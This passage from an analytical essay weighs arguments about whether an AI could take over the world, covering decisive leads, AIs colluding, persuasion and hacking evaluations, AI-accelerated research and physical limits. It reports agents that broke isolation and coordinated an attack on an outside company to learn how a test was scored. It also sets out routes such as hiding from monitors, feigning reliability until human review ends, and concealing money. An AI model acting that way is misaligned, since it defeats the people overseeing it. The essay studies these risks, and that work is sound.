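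Grace also thinks people are wrong to compare AI with unaided humans, because an AI that wants power would face people using the best AI tools of the day, and these would improve along with the AI. She compares people who can multiply large numbers in their heads with people who need a calculator. Mental arithmetic is useful in a supermarket but hardly helps with buying a house, because using a calculator adds only seconds to a decision that takes weeks. Similarly, an AI might greatly outperform humans with tools in a fast exchange such as a cyberattack, but have only a small advantage in a project that lasts years. This reply works only if the tools are available and don't have conflicting goals themselves, and Grace allows that training might produce goal-directed systems whether or not developers want them.

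### Turning ability into practical capability

The difference between intelligence and power most obviously threatens premise 2. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who criticizes Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom argues that a small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance. Davis answers that much larger increases came earlier in evolution and had no such effect. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be to us as we are to a mouse, and Davis asks what would happen if it were more like what an elephant is to a mouse.

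Grace gives a more concrete version of this objection. Like Henrich, she thinks that people owe most of their power to their society rather than to their own intelligence. An AI somewhat cleverer than a person would therefore not automatically have somewhat better weapons than humans do, because it would have to do the work of a whole society to compete with one in making them. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, employed about a hundred thousand people, and it still took several years even though the mathematician John von Neumann was one of them.

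Karnofsky's copies could do that in theory, since 300 million workers would be enough for 3,000 Manhattan Projects. Grace agrees that AIs could make rapid progress if their combined ability exceeded that of a great many people. They disagree more about whether such a population would exist all at once and work for itself than about what it could do. Grace expects AIs to sell their work through the ordinary economy, with the money going to their owners. In that case, their discoveries would add to the technology everyone can use, and the AIs would have no wealth or weapons of their own. They might also have no legal rights, and people might distrust them.

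Grace also points out that much of the case for AI takeover would apply to corporations. A large corporation can do things that no individual can, it pursues goals that differ from those of the public, and it seeks resources and influence. Corporations cause real problems, but they haven't taken control of the world from humanity. Grace anticipates the obvious reply that corporations consist of people who can refuse orders or tell the newspapers, and who have to live in the same world as everyone else. An AI with no human staff would lack these restraints. But if these restraints are what stop corporations from taking control, some of them would also apply to an AI that depended on human staff, suppliers and customers.

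Bostrom's faster scenario relies on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Grace replies that technology has helped to improve technology for centuries, so we can't infer how fast a loop runs from the fact that it exists. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* says that early writers often pictured an AI that people programmed explicitly, which might rewrite itself in hours or weeks. According to the paper, today's language models would probably take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, because they need lengthy training. Several projects might advance together during that time, and the size of the gap between them would then matter.

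### What a lead is worth

A lead in time can be turned into a ratio. If capability doubles every d months and one project is L months ahead of another, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d).

If capability doubles every four months, the leader is about 1.7 times as capable as a rival three months behind. If it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable as that rival.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
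|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |

This is why Bostrom cares so much about the speed of takeoff. If progress speeds up, the leader's advantage over a rival exactly three months behind multiplies, even though the rival makes the same progress three months later.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that a small group could get far enough ahead to outcompete the rest of the world. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, he says that new technologies normally spread because their owners gain more by selling or leasing them than by keeping them to themselves. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive, which is about 13.3 doublings. If capability doubled every four months, the team would need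 a lead of almost four and a half years. If it doubled every month, the team would need a little over a year. Christiano considers such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

A commenter replied that the team might need to control only a small but well-chosen part of the world economy, such as the armies of all the countries in the northern hemisphere. The commenter added that the team could steal resources instead of making them. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to war, which also takes a lot of equipment and personnel. He thought a company that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets seized by governments than to steal everybody else's.

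Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, argues that a modest lead could be enough to prevail, even without a sudden jump (Kokotajlo, 2019). He starts from Christiano's own picture of the future, which is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of thirty years before. Warships from 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860, once iron-hulled steamships appeared. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster.

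He also explains how one project could get ahead without producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Each project can use all public innovations plus those it has discovered and kept secret, so the project with the most secret innovations has the most to work with. Suppose 100 innovations become public every month, the leader hoards 10 more, and its closest rival hoards 8. After a year the leader can use 1,320 and the rival 1,296. The gap has grown from 2 to 24, but the leader is still only about 2% ahead. Kokotajlo also assumes that innovations speed up the discovery of more innovations. Without that assumption, hoarding would not produce anything like a thirty-year lead.

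Kokotajlo expects that secrets would not leak 10 or 100 times faster than today, since the people and institutions would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He admits that England tried to keep its early industrial technology to itself and failed, but he thinks entire economies leak much more than AI projects do. As for money, AI companies can already go years without making a profit. He concludes that there is at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would become able to take over the world, though he says he is not very confident in the argument.

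Part of Kokotajlo's reasoning is too generous to the leader. In his example, the lead shrinks to six months, which he compares to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he began with, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, so progress would have to be at least 60 times faster for the lead to reach his thirty-year mark. His comparison to the Germany of 1939 attacking the world of 1910 is also flawed, because it sends the whole country back in time, including its tanks, aircraft and factories. An AI project that is ahead in research has better designs than its rivals but may not have built anything yet.

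We can't read any of these ratios as a chance of winning. Suppose the leader is 8 times as capable as everyone else. If the odds of victory equaled that ratio, the leader would win about 89% of the time. If they equaled its square root, the leader would win 74% of the time, and if they equaled its square, 98%. We have no evidence about which formula to use, or whether any formula of this kind is right. Kokotajlo borrows the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. But his ratings for countries are guesses, whereas chess ratings are calculated from the results of many games.

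What is doubling also matters. An AI that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as good at designing a weapon, and halving the cost of running an AI allows twice as many copies but doesn't make any of them smarter. The ratio compares one AI project with another, so it leaves out the armies, factories and police on each side.

### Rival projects and AIs that defend humans

Most people's first reply to the argument is that humans will have AIs too. If an AI attacks a bank or a power grid, the bank or grid operator can use other AIs to find and fix the weakness. Grace describes a future in which superhuman prosecutors face superhuman defense lawyers and the courts go on much as before. For this to work, defenders need good enough AIs that they can trust and have put in place before the attack.

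Karnofsky thinks a balance of power among AIs would not prevent takeover if the AIs took each other's side. He says the important comparison is between the total resources of AIs and the total resources of humans. In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's essay, somebody defending MIRI made the same point by comparing AIs to dragons. A city might have a hundred dragons instead of one, each with an owner who believes it will serve his interests. The owners would still have to be right about how the dragons will behave once they are strong enough to burn down the city.

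But AIs have no general reason to side with each other merely because they are AIs. Two AIs with different goals compete for the same chips and electricity, and each could lose everything if the other took control. An AI that wanted something humans could provide might do better by reporting another AI's plot than by joining it. Copies of a single model are more likely to cooperate, since they may have the same goal. So the strength of the defense depends partly on how many different systems the world relies on, and how different they really are. If every bank and army used copies of one model, even a billion copies would provide little balance.

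In a 2007 talk, which a commenter on Grace's summary transcribed, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed using AIs to restrain each other. He imagined a large population of AIs and humans living under a shared constitution. Humans would probably think too slowly to monitor the AIs, but the AIs could monitor each other, and each would have an interest in stopping anyone who broke the rules. This might prevent one AI from seizing control. But it would not obviously protect humans, since AIs that could enforce the constitution could presumably also agree to change it.

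Conflict between AIs could still be bad for humans, and so could conflict between humans. Commenting on Grace's summary, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover might look more like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them or covertly manipulating events, than like robots fighting humans. The AI would not have to match the combined power of humanity, because much of humanity would be fighting for it. Premise 3 would then be false in its simple form, because rivals could match the AI's own resources, but the AI might still win.

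Governments might also act before any project gained a decisive advantage. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, they accept that such an advantage is possible in theory, but argue that a country that believed this would have a strong incentive to sabotage any rival that was getting close, through cyberattacks or even by bombing its facilities. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

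The threat of sabotage is plausible because advanced AI depends on large data centers, which are easy to damage and hard to hide. Temporary damage can also be enough. If the leading project is four months ahead, an attack that delays it by four months eliminates its lead.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. They argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it increased military capability extremely quickly and could undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. If progress were gradual, rivals would keep up or intervene. If it were rapid and rivals expected it, they would see the project as a threat to their survival and might risk a limited attack on data centers and chip factories. A country could escape this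 danger only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or believed they could win the race themselves.

These are good reasons to doubt that a government could build its way to world domination while other nuclear powers watched, but weaker reasons to doubt that an AI could. A foreign government would be watching for a rival state's attempt at dominance, and might see nothing worth attacking in an apparently ordinary commercial system with goals its owners didn't know about. Bombing a data center also achieves less once an AI has copies on other machines. The threat of sabotage works best while an AI is still confined to a known building, which is also when its operators have the best chance of stopping it.

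### Whether humans would act in time

At the start, humans own nearly everything an AI would need, including the computers it runs on. Premise 4 is that either this advantage is too small or humans won't use it in time. MIRI mainly argues that humans won't use it in time. It says a superintelligence "will not offer a fair fight" and would make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively. The AI could prepare many takeover attempts at once, and only one would have to succeed.

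Repeated action raises an AI's chance of being caught as well as its chance of success. If an AI makes five independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%. But if it makes ten preparations, each with a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure is about 40%. An AI that needs to stay hidden therefore has a reason to do less, even if it grows more slowly as a result. MIRI would probably reply that a superintelligence would keep the chance of exposure very low. That may be true, but premise 4 then depends on how much better than humans the AI is at deception in particular.

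Less capable systems will presumably try to deceive people before a superintelligence does, and they will do it badly. MIRI expects these early failures to mislead observers, who may decide that the behavior isn't dangerous. Karnofsky also expects warning signs, including occasional AIs caught trying to steal or lie, but he doesn't think they would make the world stop using AI. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which most people who oppose the government avoid hopeless attacks, then join quickly once they see a chance of success.

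Grace is more hopeful, because she thinks there may be decades in which AIs do only a small share of the world's thinking. Humans would then get a lot of practice dealing with AIs that try to gain power before any could take over. This argument also depends on how fast the change happens, since banks, armies and governments could change their procedures over ten years of minor incidents but not over ten weeks.

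Even people who recognized the danger might hesitate to act on it. If a company finds that its own system is dangerous and stops, a less careful competitor can carry on. Shutting AI down also becomes more expensive as businesses come to depend on it, so people may be unwilling to do it even while they still can. Karnofsky adds that an AI headquarters could protect itself as many small countries do today, by having allies and being able to do enough damage to deter an attack. It could not yet defeat humanity at that point, but it would only need to be left alone while it grew.

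## Persuasion, hacking, research and coordination as routes to power

An AI would need abilities as well as time to grow more powerful. Bostrom lists the six that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world, and *Superintelligence 8* summarizes how each would be useful.

| Ability | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence |
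| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

Bostrom calls these abilities superpowers. An AI has one only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization in that area, so being better than the best human hacker would not be enough. However, the AI would not need all six at the start, since it might gain the others by improving itself.

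Researchers have mostly used a lower bar, comparing AI systems with individual human experts in persuasion, hacking and some kinds of research. Coordination does not appear in Bostrom's list, which describes a single AI. But a population of copies like Karnofsky's would need it, because 300 million workers who can't agree on a plan would have little combined power.

### Persuasion

An AI holds no office and owns no property, but it can talk to people who do. If it persuaded an engineer to widen its access, or convinced an auditor that its odd behavior was harmless, it would gain power without hacking anything. On a larger scale, it might win votes or donations for a party that favored it.

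*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured every persuader's effect against that group.

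| Human persuaders | Number | Conversations | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 1,108 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 993 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 1,081 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

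All of the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue for, spent about eight paid hours on research, and had good reason to try hard because they were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the coached round, 43 of them practiced against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

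The AI's lead seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people were very poor at telling when their partner had made things up. So the experiments don't show that an AI argues better than a world champion, sentence for sentence. On a phone call, where it could speak only about as fast as a person, it might lose much of its lead.

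In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate. They hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity Save the Children for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving. This fading matters less if an AI needs a single action, such as an engineer handing over a password, than if it needs lasting support, such as voters staying persuaded until election day.

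However, the engineer has a job to lose, and nobody in these experiments risked more than £1. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked with strangers, and people outside a survey can close the chat window. A million conversations of 14 minutes each would take about 233,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 117 full-time employees. A large political party could hire that many people. The main difficulty in mass persuasion is therefore getting a million people to sit through the conversation, and an AI would face it too. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness.

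An AI would do better where people already come to it for advice, since it would not have to find an audience. The experiments did not test what happens when someone talks to the same system every day for a year. Repetition might keep the effect from fading, or people might learn to discount what the system tells them.

### Hacking

An AI could use hacking to get computing power and money without anyone's consent, and it might use the same skills to escape from its developer's computers.

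The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, measures these skills in two ways. The first is a set of "capture the flag" tasks, in which the system has to break into software to find hidden data. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. But each task tests a particular skill in isolation, while real attacks require dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts from hours to weeks. AISI therefore also built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

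In AISI's April tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of the attack in a range called The Last Ones and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

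With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds six times could have a true success rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%, so the gap between the two companies' models may be due to chance. Small differences in reliability also compound over many steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its attacks, and at 98.4% to finish 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but this calculation suggests that a modest gain in reliability could double the number of completed attacks.

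A defended network would be harder to attack. AISI gave the system explicit instructions and access. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that the tests begin after a model has gained a first foothold in the network, so they don't measure whether it can break in. The model also got ten fresh starts. In a real company, a clumsy first attempt might alert the security staff, who could disconnect machines and change passwords before the second. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance of alerting someone, an attacker would get through all of them unnoticed only about 19% of the time, and a model that finished 60% of its attacks would finish about 12% without detection.

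Cost was another reason for doubt in the spring. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculated from AISI's April figures that a human expert would have done the job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. That comparison may soon have become outdated, because within weeks the newer version finished twice as many attacks. Price also matters less to an AI running on stolen hardware than to a company deciding whom to hire.

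The ability seems to extend to real software. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview came out. Epoch AI thinks AI was probably finding them. Attackers could use such discoveries, but disclosure also lets the software's owners repair it. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on who runs the best model first and how quickly everyone else installs the repairs.

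This ability was not unique to one system, either. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. An AI with either model's skills would have fallen far short of Bostrom's threshold, since its victims could have paid to use the other model to defend themselves.

### Research

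Two of Bostrom's six abilities involve research, one into AI itself and the other into technology such as weapons. The evidence about AI research is much better, because AI companies have started to measure how much of their own work their systems do.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that rates its research and development on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, full autonomy would require it to identify a problem, decide what to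 do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

Progress doesn't necessarily speed up when AI does a larger share of the work. Anthropic's threshold for acceleration, as described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two.

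METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's combined index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was that progress had become about twice as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

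In METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from reading it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for doubled progress. The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters for what Anthropic has promised to do, but hardly matters for whether AI could gain power through research. With either number, the feedback loop Bostrom described has begun to speed up progress at one company, with humans still directing it.

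The evidence has serious gaps, however. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* lists other limits that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate how much the models have improved, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, making the recent pace look faster by comparison.

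People inside Anthropic also reported gains far larger than a doubling. Staff who used its most capable internal model said that, on average, they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, so the staff may be exaggerating. But both numbers could be right if AI speeds up only part of the process. If it made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% alone, the whole process would go

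1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0

times as fast. Making that 55% instantaneous would raise the total only to about 2.2. For another large gain, AI would have to take over more of the remaining 45%. METR expects that fully autonomous work may soon play a larger role, and it saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress. Cotra points out that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That is a big "if", since a measured doubling tells us how fast the loop has run so far and not whether each turn will be quicker than the last.

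We know less about research outside software. Models have become very good at reproducing published work done entirely on a computer. Success on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Laboratory biology also requires practical skills that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words.

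Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps with that kind of work by randomly assigning novices to do laboratory tasks with or without language models. They found no significant difference in how many novices completed the whole series of tasks. The best models already outperformed experts on written biology tests, so benchmark scores may be a poor guide to how much a model helps in the laboratory. But models newer than those from mid-2025 may be better at helping beginners. The trial also didn't test what an AI could do by hiring trained technicians, who already have the practical skills that novices lack.

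### Coordination

If copies of one model do cooperate more easily than human conspirators, they could gain power by dividing up a project too large for any one of them and by getting around safeguards designed for agents that work alone.

The clearest evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later let outside investigators spend six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents were apparently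 trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI identified and contained them.

This is a lot of cooperation without wages, contracts or managers. The agents sent an average of about 58 messages each, and well over half of the agents joined in. The episode also supports the argument that an AI might come into conflict with people without wanting power for its own sake. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents attacked an outside company to find out how a test worked.

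Still, the incident is not a small version of Karnofsky's scenario. The agents were all taking the same kind of test, so they had a similar aim from the start. Agents that worked for different owners, or had to divide something scarce, might cooperate much less. About 500 of the 1,200 did not take part in the attack, although that doesn't mean they objected to it. We also can't infer from one incident how often such groups form. OpenAI did not set out to measure coordination, so nobody knows how many other groups of agents had the same opportunity and ignored it.

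The number of agents that companies now run makes the question more pressing. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Anthropic designed its monitoring partly to catch behavior that develops gradually across several agents. But the number of blocked actions doesn't measure how many harmful ones the monitor missed, and a plan spread over hundreds of transcripts might look innocent in each of them.

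### The steps that humans still control

Of these four abilities, persuasion in text is the only one in which AI systems have clearly beaten human experts in a controlled comparison. In hacking, they can finish work that would take a skilled person many hours, though AISI has shown this only on networks built for testing. In AI research, Claude does parts of the work much faster than people, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarizes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Coordination has no human comparison because nobody has put 1,200 human strangers in the same position.

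Much of this work still depends on people. Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the main constraint as Claude writes more of the code. These delays give people a chance to notice problems, but they also cost money, so a company has a reason to remove them as it comes to trust its AI more. An AI that wanted more freedom could therefore get it by being reliable until the company stopped using human reviewers, without having to defeat them.

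Money gives an AI power only as long as other people accept it. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried that a trading AI could collect trillions of dollars and use them to gain power. Another replied that the world would sooner close the stock markets, or make traders turn up in person and sign on paper, than let one participant own so much. That may be too confident, since an AI could spread its holdings among thousands of companies and human partners. Even then, it would depend on banks to honor its payments and courts to enforce its contracts. It would have to hide who owned the money, or spend it on something more useful before anyone froze the accounts.

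An AI would find it harder to do without machines than without approval or money. Every system in these studies ran on chips people had bought, in buildings people supplied with electricity. An AI that escaped to stolen computers would still depend on hardware that somebody else could unplug. To prevent that, it would need something like Karnofsky's "AI headquarters", or control of so many machines that unplugging them all was no longer practical.

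## What better thinking cannot overcome

To control that many machines, an AI would have to build, buy or capture them, and greater intelligence would not make concrete set faster. Better thinking can overcome some obstacles, but only slowly or not at all for others, and an AI's chance of winning depends partly on how many of these harder obstacles stand between it and control.

### The pace of the physical world

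In economics, the marginal return to labor or land is the extra output from one more unit when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes thinking about intelligence in the same way in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses at five factors that would slow these geniuses down.

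| Limiting factor | Example | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, so experiments on them take time | Learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them | Build a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Invent tools that act on the system directly, as gene editing does in biology |
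| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have to satisfy the law | Make trials cheaper, or less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

A simple formula shows how the returns can dry up. Let I be the amount of thinking that goes into a project and P the physical capacity available to it, such as laboratories and factories, and suppose that output is

2PI / (P + I).

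If P and I are both 1, output is 1. Ten times as much thinking raises output to 1.82, and a thousand times as much raises it to 1.998, but no amount raises it to 2. Doubling P doubles that limit. An AI in this position would do best to use its spare thinking to get more factories, or to find designs that need fewer of them.

Experiments also take time that faster thinking cannot remove. Suppose developing a new drug takes ten experiments, one after another, each lasting three weeks and preceded by a week of thought. The project lasts 40 weeks. If the thinking took no time, it would still last 30. MIRI's nation of fast scientists would get through about 5,700 years of thought in those 30 weeks. They could use some of it to choose better experiments, and if four were enough, the project would take 12 weeks.

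Amodei is optimistic about savings of this kind. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year in tools and techniques, and that these discoveries arguably account for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks enough talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. The delay seems to have come more from a shortage of ideas than of equipment. Amodei expects the other factors to limit AI at first, and AI to increasingly find ways around them, although physical laws will remain.

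Some commenters on a forum copy of *Machines of Loving Grace* thought Amodei still underestimates AI, because he pictures AIs only a little smarter than the best humans, when later ones could be much smarter and far more numerous. One doubted that anyone could be sure a bottleneck had no way round it, since AIs might put more intellectual labor into finding one than our whole civilization has spent on any topic. Another thought humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. This may all be true eventually, but somebody has to build the robots first, and the commenters offer no evidence about how long that would take.

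Amodei is also describing an AI that shares our aims and would not want to break laws or harm people. A hostile AI could skip the clinical trials, but unlike his geniuses, it would need to hide what it was doing. A company can order a thousand machine tools and explain why it wants them, whereas a hidden AI would have to buy them slowly or invent a story. The physical world slows both sides down, but the delay favors humans because they already have the factories.

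### Unpredictability

In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow until they dominate the outcome. If errors double every d days, then measuring the starting point k times more precisely adds

d × log₂(k)

days of foresight. With errors that double every two days, a thousandfold improvement in measurement adds about 20 days, and a millionfold improvement adds about 40. So the effort multiplies while the foresight only adds up.

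Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the disks on the board. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as a disk. Even if someone could measure the position a thousand times more precisely, they could predict only a little over four more bounces. Quantum mechanics limits measurement at the scale of atoms, and AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that no amount of intelligence removes that limit.

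In weather, errors in small features such as clouds grow faster than errors in large storm systems, so each gain in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first doubling of precision added two days, and each further doubling added half as much as the last, no amount of precision could add more than four days. For this reason meteorologists have long put the limit of day-to-day forecasting at about two weeks. Useful forecasts in the middle latitudes now reach about ten days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate by Zhang and colleagues that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend them to about 15 days.

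Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit. They took GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and repeatedly adjusted its starting conditions until its forecast matched the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86%, and their longest forecasts still had some skill at 33 days. But a forecaster can't do this in advance, because it requires knowing the later weather, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such starting conditions in time. When they gave the same conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, so many of the adjustments probably compensated for flaws in GraphCast.

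AI weather models may also make the problem look easier than it is. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent models had trouble reproducing the rapid early growth of very small errors. A model with this weakness might be easier to fit to a known outcome than the real atmosphere. The two-week limit could still be wrong, but a 33-day limit would hardly help an AI with a plan that takes years.

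The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), apply this idea to planning. They claim that companies and countries contain many people who are hard to predict and that small events can have large effects, though they don't claim that these systems are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. In such a system, a sophisticated forecaster might beat a rule of thumb easily over a week, narrowly over a year, and not at all over twenty years. Superior intelligence would then help an engineer much more than a chief executive.

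Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Since both have superb engineers, the second firm's advantage lies in its long-term strategy, where they expect extra intelligence to matter least. They think humanity would be in the first firm's position, helped by AI systems that write software or find security holes but have no long-term goals.

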